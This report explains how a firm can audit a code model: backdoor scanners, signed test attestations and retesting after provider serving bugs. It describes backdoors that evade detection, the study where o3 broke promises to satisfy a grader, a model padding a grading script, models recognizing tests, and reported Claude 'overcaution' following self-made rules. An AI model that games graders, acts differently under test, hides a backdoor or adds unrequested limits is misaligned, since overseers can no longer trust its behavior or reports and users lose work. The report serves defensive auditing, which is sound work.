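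The researchers take a reference model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a broader set of prompts and compare their activations. Each layer adds 1 − cos *θ* to the score, where *θ* is the angle between the two models' activation vectors at that layer. A layer therefore adds 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

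Prompts on topics close to the trigger can also get high scores, so an auditor may not have to guess the trigger exactly. One test model quoted Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first. That ranking would give an auditor a good idea of what to test next.

This approach is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary topic is close to it. In tests with such strings, the triggered prompts still stood out, but only because the researchers knew the trigger and included it. The researchers also deliberately placed a few prompt groups near triggers, and none of the eight backdoors made a model write insecure code. The method is promising for generating leads, but the evidence does not support using it as a pass-or-fail check.

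The firm would also have to choose the reference carefully. Heron Base should be easy to match to Heron Coder, but if the backdoor came from Heron Base, both models would have it and their activations might agree even on triggered prompts. An independently trained model avoids this problem, though its normal differences from Heron Coder could produce more misleading scores. The lineage tests described earlier can help confirm that a reference is independent.

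A simpler tool, the linear probe, takes a fixed weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm when the total is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 99% on test models with known backdoors. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen ordinary one. The share of triggered cases the probe catches is a different measure, and it depends on where the firm sets the alarm threshold.

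Probes can detect that a model is about to misbehave without identifying the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. A probe built for one family of models may not work on another.

Other research on internal activity starts with more information than a buyer has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the researchers knew the triggers. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and tried to find the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

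### Scanning a code model for planted flaws

Yan and colleagues' detector, CodeScan, searches for the insecure code instead of the trigger. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the planted code, it tends to complete the rest even if the trigger is absent, and CodeScan relies on this.

1. The tester chooses a type of vulnerability and collects 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code in which it could occur.
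2. CodeScan adds one token to the end of each piece and asks the model to continue. It repeats this for every token in a vocabulary, as far as time allows.
3. It converts each line of the continuations into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and ignores details such as variable names. It then checks whether the same structure keeps recurring.
4. If so, another language model judges whether the recurring code contains the chosen vulnerability. CodeScan flags the model if it does.

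Comparing structure matters because two insecure programs can work the same way but share few tokens. Ordinary code is also repetitive. For example, many models complete a list of months the same way every time. BAIT, an older detector that looks for repeated tokens, flagged 19 of the 27 clean models.

CodeScan recovered the correct insecure pattern in 81 of the 84 poisoned models and a wrong one in the other three. A scan for one type of vulnerability took about an hour on average. The researchers stopped each scan after six hours and treated the model as clean if they had found nothing. A longer search might find more backdoors but might also raise more false alarms. The measured false-alarm rate of 2 in 27 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 24%.

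CodeScan's main limitation is that the tester has to name the vulnerability in advance. The main experiments covered three: cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser; disabled certificate checks; and services that accept connections from any network. The researchers also report success with two others. None of the five was a missing permission check, which the security tests described earlier suggest is a serious weakness of current models. Because CodeScan examines short completions, it may also miss a flaw that a coding agent spreads over several files.

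A buyer of a hosted model can use this method only if the service will continue a given piece of code. A service that accepts only chat messages may not allow this.

Developers can also search the training data. The spectral signature method computes a model's internal representation of each training example and gives high scores to examples whose representations differ from the average in the same few directions. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) tested the method against three kinds of triggers: fixed code, randomly varied code and code adapted to its surroundings.

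The usual settings were not the best choice in two thirds of the scenarios. In one of these, the backdoor worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time after cleaning with better ones. No single configuration was best against every attack. The false-alarm rate is also high by design. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the developer removes 15%, at least 14 of every 15 discarded examples are clean. The firm cannot run this check without Northlake's data, but it can ask whether Northlake ran it and with which settings.

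### What an alarm or a clean result means

Nobody knows how many published models contain backdoors. Suppose that one candidate model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested, and that the scanner detects 88% of these backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A clean result lowers the probability of such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. An alarm raises it only to about 1 in 58, because false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones.

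Unlike a clean result, an alarm gives the firm something specific to investigate. Microsoft's scanner provides a candidate trigger, and CodeScan provides a piece of insecure code. The firm can run the same tasks with and without the suspected trigger and count the flaws, using fresh prompts so that it does not repeat a chance result.

A trigger that works every time may still have arisen by accident. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied normally trained code models in 44 scenarios and found that natural backdoors were common. These are words or pieces of code that push a model toward a wrong answer because of accidental patterns in its training data. They were weaker than planted backdoors but harder to distinguish from ordinary inputs. Training the model to unlearn a natural backdoor worked well once the researchers had found it, while other defenses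 gave inconsistent results. The firm should treat both natural and planted backdoors as defects.

The firm can also test a list of possible triggers, such as dates, product names and signs that the code is going into production. Testing 200 triggers on 20 tasks each takes 4,000 runs. This works much better than running 4,000 random prompts if the list includes the real trigger, but is of little use otherwise.

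No combination of these methods can prove that a model is clean, because cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

### Models that recognize a test or serve the grader

A model can also behave differently during testing even if no one planted a trigger. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's work, and the model may learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward instead of what users want. When both lead to the same behavior, ordinary tests cannot show which one the model learned to do.

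Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which finishing the work meant breaking a promise.

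The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

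The tendency to side with the grader also increased on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over matters such as which quotation marks to use. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the rates do not describe the released model. The results still matter to a buyer because coding models receive a lot of this grader-based training, and passing the visible tests is an obvious thing to reward. In one example from the paper, a model found a grading script and added irrelevant code to satisfy it.

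Models can also recognize a test of this tendency. In another example, GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between the user's and the grader's preferences was a test, and sided with the user. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happens. Anthropic similarly warns that a model may behave differently in its audits if it recognizes the evaluation.

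Repeating the o3 experiment would require the firm to train several copies of Heron Coder, whereas a paired test can use the existing model. The firm can prepare two versions of its 60 tasks based on past vulnerabilities. One reads like an ordinary developer request, and the other mentions that an automated grader will check the code for security. Both ask for the same secure result, so they differ only in whether they indicate a test. With seven runs per task, or 420 runs of each version, the firm would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 50% secure code, if the runs were independent.

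If the model does better when it expects to be graded, the firm should rely on the results from the test version that looks like ordinary work. Even if the scores match, the model may have recognized both versions as tests. The firm can make that less likely by using realistic repositories and normal working instructions.

The firm should also run its final tests on the serving stack it will deploy, because *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can make a model behave differently on an auditor's hardware than on the user's.

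## Recording test results so that others can rely on them

So far, the firm's test results exist only in its own files. Suppose the American water utility among its customers asks for evidence about the model that helps write its software. The firm could send a behavioral attestation, which is a signed statement that a particular model, in a particular configuration, gave particular results on a particular test. The utility could check this statement, whereas if the firm sent a spreadsheet, the utility could not check which model the figures describe or whether someone had edited them.

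Package security has little equivalent to a model's recorded test results. According to CoSAI, signed claims about ordinary software usually cover a file's integrity or how it was made, while models also need claims about properties such as a test score.

### The in-toto format

in-toto is an open-source framework for signed statements about software, and the model-signing standard described earlier already uses it to list a model's hashes. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement consists of a format version, a subject, a type and the content, which in-toto calls the predicate. The subject is one or more files, which software identifies purely by hash. A signed envelope carries the statement. Xygeni's *Attestation format* explains that an envelope can hold several signatures, so an outside witness could sign as well as the tester.

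The in-toto software library has a ready-made type for test results, but it suits packages better than models. The type has fields for an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of tests that passed, failed or raised warnings. It has no dedicated field for a failure rate, a confidence interval or an expiry date. The firm can define its own type, and in-toto accepts proposals for new ones.

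Here is a statement for the firm's test on 60 past vulnerabilities. The results are invented, the hashes are shortened, and plain labels replace the web addresses that normally identify the format and type.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "heron-coder-30b-4bit.gguf",
    "digest": {"sha256": "4be1...c07a"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "behavioral-test v1",
  "predicate": {
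    "servingStack": {"manifest": "91d3...", "gpu": "NVIDIA H100"},
    "systemPrompt": "77d0...",
    "agentAndTools": "0ac5...",
    "testSet": {"sha256": "e2f8...", "tasks": 60},
    "scorer": {"version": "2.3", "sha256": "5b19..."},
    "sampling": {"temperature": 0.7, "maxTokens": 32000},
    "runs": {"perTask": 5, "total": 300, "excluded": 0},
    "result": {"workingAndSecure": 129, "passMark": 120,
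               "rate": 0.43, "interval95": [0.33, 0.53]},
    "tester": "the firm's model-testing team",
    "tested": "2026-11-20",
    "expires": "2027-05-20"
  }
}
```

Each field prevents a particular kind of misrepresentation:

| Field | What someone could do without it |
|---|---|
| Subject (hash of the weights) | Test the full-precision model and deploy the 4-bit copy |
| Serving stack | Test with one chat template or GPU and deploy with another |
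| System prompt | Ask for secure code during the test only |
| Agent and tools | Give the agent a security scanner that developers will not have |
| Test set | Drop the tasks that the model failed |
| Scorer | Count flaws with a scanner that misses most of them |
| Sampling settings | Allow much longer outputs than developers will get |
| Number of runs | Report the best of several attempts |
| Result with interval | Present a lucky score as a precise one |
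| Tester | Pass off the developer's own test as independent |
| Test and expiry dates | Present an old result as current |

Some of these differences are large. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.9% on a standard knowledge test at 16-bit precision and 51.4% at 4 bits, although a smaller context size also contributed to the gap. The interval also depends on how the tester calculates it. The firm's 129 successes in 300 runs give an interval of 33% to 53% if the calculation allows for the similarity between runs of the same task, and 37% to 49% if it treats all runs as independent. The definition of the statement's type should therefore specify the method.

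Public reports rarely include this much detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports omitted at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

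### Fixing the pass mark in advance

The statement above includes a pass mark but does not prove that the firm chose it before seeing the score. PRML, an open-source format whose developer is seeking funding on Manifund, addresses this. Before the test, the tester writes the pass mark, metric, dataset and other details in a file, hashes it, and gets a timestamp for the hash from an independent service. Anyone can later check the file against the timestamped hash.

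PRML cannot yet link the file to evidence from the run, and the developer says almost no one has adopted it. A tester could also timestamp several pass marks and reveal only the one that suits the result, so the utility should ask for the hash before the test starts.

PRML addresses a common problem. Its developer read 29 case studies from a Singapore testing program that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only three. One assurance company objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That is enough for a client who receives the plan, but does not help outsiders who see only the result.

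### Statements about hosted models

For a hosted model, testers usually have to record a version name instead of a hash of the weights, but that name may not show which configuration was tested. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) call a claim "unbound" if nobody can later recover which configuration it described. They collected 69,600 system fingerprints, which are codes OpenAI returns with its responses, for six model names over two months. None of the names, including those of dated versions, was stable enough to identify one configuration.

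An attestation for a hosted model should record every identifier the provider returns and the exact dates of the test. The result is good evidence about the service on those dates, but weaker evidence about it afterwards.

### Trusting the signer

The utility's simplest option is to trust the signer's claims, which requires almost no resources and works for a model of any size. CoSAI reasons that anyone caught in a false claim will lose credibility. That risk gives little protection against an unknown signer or a falsehood that nobody discovers.

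Even the word "verified" can mean very little. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* uses it for results that came through the organization's own account, while Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* uses it for tests run on Hugging Face's computing service with a particular open-source tool. The latter is much closer to a behavioral attestation, and people can already use it. But Hugging Face still describes the feature as a work in progress, and an entry needs only a dataset, a task and a score, with the dataset's version optional.

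An independent tester usually has less reason to overstate the model's performance, though the utility should find out who is paying the tester. Repeating the firm's full test plan would cost about as much as the original, more than $50,000, unless the tester could reuse the firm's tasks. The utility also has to trust the tester's competence. For an open-weight model, the hash shows that the tester had the right file.

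### Running the test inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor described earlier, can replace some of this trust. The design by Schnabl and colleagues works as follows:

1. If the model is too large for the hardware, one protected environment quantizes it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. The developer and the auditor check the hardware's report, then send the model and the test in encrypted form. Neither sees the other's files.
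3. The protected environment runs the test and releases one overall score. It signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and a public log stores the statement.
4. When someone later uses the model, another protected environment loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. It signs each response together with the prompt and the test score.

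The prototype ran the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure appears to come from the run on ordinary processors without protection.

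Protected GPUs remove most of this overhead. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8% throughput loss on NVIDIA H100s, and ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights inside protected Intel processors. Heron Coder's 4-bit file would fit on one H100. But neither study tested a coding agent, which also needs a protected place to run its commands and the programs it writes.

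Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, extends the approach to secret source code and describes how it could work for a secret model behind an open-source server. A user would compare the hash of the weights in the server's hardware report with the hash in the test statement. The developer could run the test once and reuse the statement for every deployment. Imamura has built only a small demonstration, which runs a static analyzer on a Python script.

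The hardware can also be compromised. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a processor's signing key, which lets the attacker forge reports. Because the attack requires physical access, a neutral company such as a cloud provider should host the machine. If the manufacturer revokes a compromised version of the platform, statements signed under it no longer pass verification, and the tester has to run the test again.

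### Proving the computation mathematically

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed zero-knowledge proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, which remove the need to trust the machine that runs the test. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each test answer, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

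The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of about 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, with only 16 tokens of text. Both models are very small by current standards. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B and 2.4 seconds to check it. For the 13-billion-weight version, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds per pass through the model, after 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. The proofs cover different amounts of text, so these times are only roughly comparable.

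Researchers are trying two ways to speed up proving. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the model separately, so many machines can share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* cuts proving time to milliseconds by revealing the values along a path through the network. Its proof is much larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and must include some of the weights.

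Even a complete proof of this kind covers only the model's arithmetic. For a coding agent, the tester would also have to prove that the agent's commands, the finished program and the attacks all ran as recorded. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for jobs that take as much computation as building software.

| Basis for trust | Extra cost | Largest model reported | What remains unproved | Status |
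|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's word | Almost none | No limit | Whether the test happened as described | In use |
| Independent tester | The tester's fee | No limit | The tester's honesty and competence | In use |
| Trusted hardware | 4 to 8% of throughput on a GPU; about 48 times the GPU cost in the prototype | 8 billion weights for a full test, 70 billion for running a model | The security of the hardware | Prototypes |
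| Mathematical proof | Minutes of computing per pass | 13 billion weights | The agent's actions and the scoring | Research |

None of the four shows that the test was good. For a buyer today, an independent tester is the most practical choice, and protected GPUs are the most promising addition.

### Attesting the training and the rest of a model's life

Signed statements can also cover training. Nobody could verify the training data entry in the firm's record for Heron Coder. With *AIBoMGen* (2026), the platform that runs the training job produces and signs an AI bill of materials and an in-toto record with the hashes of the dataset and the finished model. If Northlake trained on such a platform run by another company, the firm would no longer depend only on Northlake's word. *AIBoMGen* is a proof of concept that signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole the key could forge its records.

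Developers can also prove mathematically how a model was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove that further training followed a declared dataset and policy. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter (a set of added weights trained while the original ones stay fixed). At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that producing a proof for 512 tokens takes 16 to 131 seconds on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. Neither method rules out a backdoor, because a developer can truthfully declare a dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents.

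*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements about the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each output. Each statement includes the hash of the one before it. For a quantized copy, the chain would record the rounding error in every layer, and users would reject copies with unusually large errors. That check would probably miss Liu and Tsai's attack, which changed a model's answer while keeping every alteration small.

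Sharif's proposal does not cover tests of behavior, so the firm's results would still need a separate statement. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission does not imply IETF endorsement. The draft's stated expiry date, October 2, 2026, has passed.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that would check all these statements before a model enters training or deployment. A developer would supply signed claims about the model's training data, code, settings, file format, scans and tests, and the permissions it needs. The gate would verify the signatures, run its own scans, and then allow, quarantine or block the model.

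In the proposal's example, an unsigned model arrives in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, so that someone can convert the file or supply the evidence. The proposal is a four-page position paper with no experimental results yet, and it acknowledges that static analysis cannot fully detect backdoors.

### Whether a proven test result is worth having

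The main objection to behavioral attestations is that they prove someone ran a test, not that the model is safe. A model with a backdoor can pass an honest test. A developer can also run 20 tests and publish only the best result, and Imamura points out that trusted hardware does not prevent this. A signature might even make a weak test look authoritative.

Ristea and Mavroudis offer the best reply, dividing a safety claim into two parts: that some configuration behaved well, and that the system now in use is that configuration. An attestation supports the second part by identifying the configuration. Without it, even an excellent test gives the utility no reliable information about the model writing its software. They describe this kind of link as necessary but not sufficient for a safety claim.

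This reply is convincing only if the person relying on the result has a say in the test. Imamura advises that person to specify the configuration they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. The utility could name the test set, the scorer and the number of runs, and ask for every result, including failures.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a scheme in which a government agency signs the hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software when it adopts its policy. The agency stores the signed hashes in a public log, so it can't change any of these components later without being noticed. A signed result from a demanding test is more useful to the utility than a mathematical proof that a model passed an easy one.

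### What voids a result

A test result no longer applies to the firm's system when any part of the recorded configuration changes. Further training and quantization change the hash of the weights, so software that checks the statement's subject will reject the new file. A new system prompt, tool or GPU leaves that hash unchanged, so the same check will wrongly accept the old result. To prevent this, the firm's admission gate has to compare the other fields too, or the firm can list all the hashes in one file and make that file the subject.

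- **Further training** can change behavior that it was not meant to affect. Hirundo's political retraining of Qwen3-Coder also changed how often the model's applications leaked secrets.
- **Quantization** can lower a score or release a hidden backdoor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy a full-size model and rely on the audit of its quantized copy. That is too generous, because linked hashes prove where the copy came from but not that both versions behave alike.
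- **A new prompt** can change security sharply, as the added request for secure code did for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **New tools** give the agent new ways to do damage. A test without network access is poor evidence of what the agent will do once it has access.
- **Different hardware** can change individual tokens. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that parallel processors may add numbers in different orders, which affects the rounding. The effect on a score is usually small, but FLOATDOOR showed that an attacker can exploit it.

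The firm can avoid some unnecessary retesting by running the original test on two types of GPU and listing both. It should keep voided statements, because they are still accurate records of the old configuration and provide a baseline for the new one. If the test itself turns out to be faulty, the firm should publish a signed withdrawal, because copies of the original statement will still pass signature verification.

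### Publishing tests or keeping them secret

If the firm publishes its test, the utility can judge the tasks and repeat the run, but model developers can train on those tasks. Keeping the test secret prevents this, but then the utility must trust that the tasks are relevant and the scoring is sound. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a new program from the US standards agency NIST withholds its test data from models in advance, though it will start with models that process images as well as text.

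The firm can keep the tasks secret while it is using them and publish them when it retires them. Anyone can then check that they match the hash of the test set. If the firm hashes the tasks in a Merkle tree, it can also reveal a few early and prove that they belong to the set. The utility should pick those tasks at random, since otherwise the firm could show only its best ones.

Hashing hides a file only if its contents are hard to guess, as Imamura cautions. Someone who suspects that the system prompt is a common one-line instruction can hash likely versions until one matches. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it.

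The firm has another reason to keep its 60 tasks private. They describe vulnerabilities that its software once had, and similar flaws may remain elsewhere in its code. The firm could let the utility's reviewers read the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hash, the method and the results.

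## Retesting after adoption

The signed statement about Heron Coder expires after six months, but a change to the configuration can void it sooner. A team chooses when to install a new release of a package, but other people decide when some changes to a code model's behavior take effect.

### What changes after adoption

The provider of a hosted model can change the weights, the hardware or the hidden instructions at any time. The firm runs its own copy of Heron Coder, but it still has to update the serving software and GPU drivers, if only to get security fixes.

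The firm's own staff will also change the agent's instructions and tools. Adding a sentence to the instructions about coding style changes the input to every request, yet a team may review that edit less carefully than a one-line change to its code.

The codebase can alter the results even if the whole configuration stays fixed. Sun and colleagues found that agents write less secure code when similar code elsewhere in the project is insecure. If insecure code builds up in the firm's repositories, including code that Heron Coder wrote, the model's flaw rate may rise.

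Finally, testers learn new attacks, which makes old scores look too good. The firm should keep the programs from its acceptance test and run each new attack on them as well as on new programs. If the old programs also fail, the test has become stricter and the model may be no worse.

### Why a version number promises so little

Many packages follow semantic versioning, which gives each release three numbers, such as 2.1.116. A change in the first number means the release may break programs that use the package. A change in the second means it adds compatible features, and a change in the third means it fixes bugs. Maintainers sometimes choose the wrong number, but the numbers still have a definite meaning because a package has a documented interface, and users can show that a call no longer works as documented.

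Almost any new version of a model will keep the same interface, text in and text out, but users depend on the model's behavior, which no document fully specifies. Further training changes many weights at once, so a developer cannot promise that a small update leaves all other behavior intact.

A higher version number does not mean that a model is better at everything. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, leaving it roughly as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas. They included kernel work (writing low-level code for AI chips), and a team that does such work could not have learned of the limit from the version number.

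Version numbers are still worth recording and pinning because they help a team find out which configuration produced a result.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers became worse for some users although Anthropic had not replaced the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces this to three bugs in the serving stack:

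- From August 5, the routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code had syntax errors. Engineers reversed the setting on September 2.
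- In late August, new sampling code exposed a fault in the compiler for the same chips. The software sometimes discarded the most likely token. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The compiler fault had been there for months. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but they did not know that the workaround was also hiding a deeper bug.

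Users noticed the decline in Claude's output before Anthropic understood it, and the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits their detailed reports with helping to isolate the bugs. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Willison notes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that privacy controls were another obstacle because they limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and nobody initially connected the complaints of August 29 with that day's load-balancing change.

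A customer's tests might have missed the routing bug too. If a 500-task suite made one request per task, about four requests would have gone to the wrong servers in early August, too few to change the score noticeably. At the peak, about 80 would have. But the routing tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some customers had repeated trouble and others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of Sonnet 4 requests on Google's Vertex AI. A team should test through the same service and account type that its developers use.

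InfoQ also quotes Mike Hearn, a software developer who criticized the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. The criticism is fair for the compiler fault. The software should always keep the most likely token, and an ordinary regression test can check that it does, although this fault appeared only intermittently, depending on the number of requests being processed and the surrounding operations.

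### A coding tool that got worse around the same model

The next round of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported them on April 14, 2026, nine days before the company published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The update identifies three product changes, none of which affected customers who called the models directly through the API.

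| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but less capable answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's idleness | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic knew from its tests that the first change would slightly lower intelligence in return for much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the new default. Most users kept it and later complained about the results.

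Old reasoning was supposed to be deleted once, when someone returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, the deletion was repeated on every later turn, so the agent kept working while losing its record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. A suite of short tasks that each start in a new session would never have triggered it, so the firm should include a few long sessions with a pause in the middle.

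The length instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing found no decline. Engineers then removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the drop. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to these instructions and to release riskier changes gradually.

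### OpenAI's search for a decline in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its own coding agent, after launching a new model for it on September 15, 2025. Its usage data and product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. The company assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. They found no single large cause, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

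OpenAI did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. Codex also summarizes a long conversation when it runs out of space, and evaluations confirmed that accuracy fell with each summary in a session. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model can produce made some answers switch languages mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools over time. Together these could cause a real decline for some people without any one of them standing out in an average.

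The investigation missed at least one problem. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a security measure, first released on October 1, 2025, that removed certain environment variables before Codex started. Programs that Codex ran could then no longer find some fast mathematical libraries, and they silently used slow ones. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. Fitch, an outside user, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. The fault could slow a program without changing its answer, so a suite that records only passes and failures might have missed it. The firm should also record running times, on machines set up like its developers' own.

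### Limits that a provider adds on purpose

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models because of demand, and the incidents above were bugs or misjudged product changes. In June 2026, however, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to weaken some answers without telling the user. The safeguard applied to work on frontier AI development, such as systems for training large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company estimated it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

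Researchers found this in the model's documentation, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) states that such requests now go to a Claude Opus model in the company's apps, with a notice to the user. The API blocks them by default and returns a reason. The same applies to cybersecurity requests, so a team that uses Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities may get some answers from a different model. The team's test software should count blocked and redirected requests separately.

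With 0.03% of traffic affected, a random suite of 500 requests would have had only a 14% chance of including an affected request. A company that builds AI systems would have a much higher share of affected requests. A buyer should therefore read the provider's list of restrictions and add tasks that come close to them.

In November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their research. The spokesperson Pearl quotes denied that the company weakens such answers when serving them, and blamed some of the reports on "overcaution", in which the model too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task. The public evidence is mostly individual anecdotes, which cannot settle the matter. A customer who had kept results from the same tasks in earlier months could at least check whether they had changed.

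### A schedule for retesting

The firm can afford frequent tests if it matches their size to the change. Suppose it adds 200 newly closed issues to the 300 from its acceptance test. This schedule assumes eight agents running at once and the average running time used in the test plan:

| When | What to run | Time | Drop it will usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the prompt, tools or serving stack | 100 tasks, plus unit tests of the serving software | 1.5 hours | About 10 points |
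| Every week | 500 tasks on both the current and the reference configuration | 15 hours | About 4 points |
| Every six months, and for each new model | The full acceptance test, including customer comparisons and searches for triggers | Several days | Depends on the test |

The small suite is meant to catch breakage, such as a wrong chat template, before developers encounter it. It should run through the same agent program that developers use, because testing the model directly would have missed all three of the Claude Code changes.

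The reference configuration is a frozen copy of the whole configuration that the firm originally approved, run on the same type of GPU. If the current configuration's score falls and the reference's does not, a change in the configuration is probably responsible. If both fall, the firm should look for a change in the tests or the machines that run them. A customer of a hosted model can use the provider's old version as the reference while it is available. After that, the customer can at least use a frozen open-weight model to check whether the test itself has changed.

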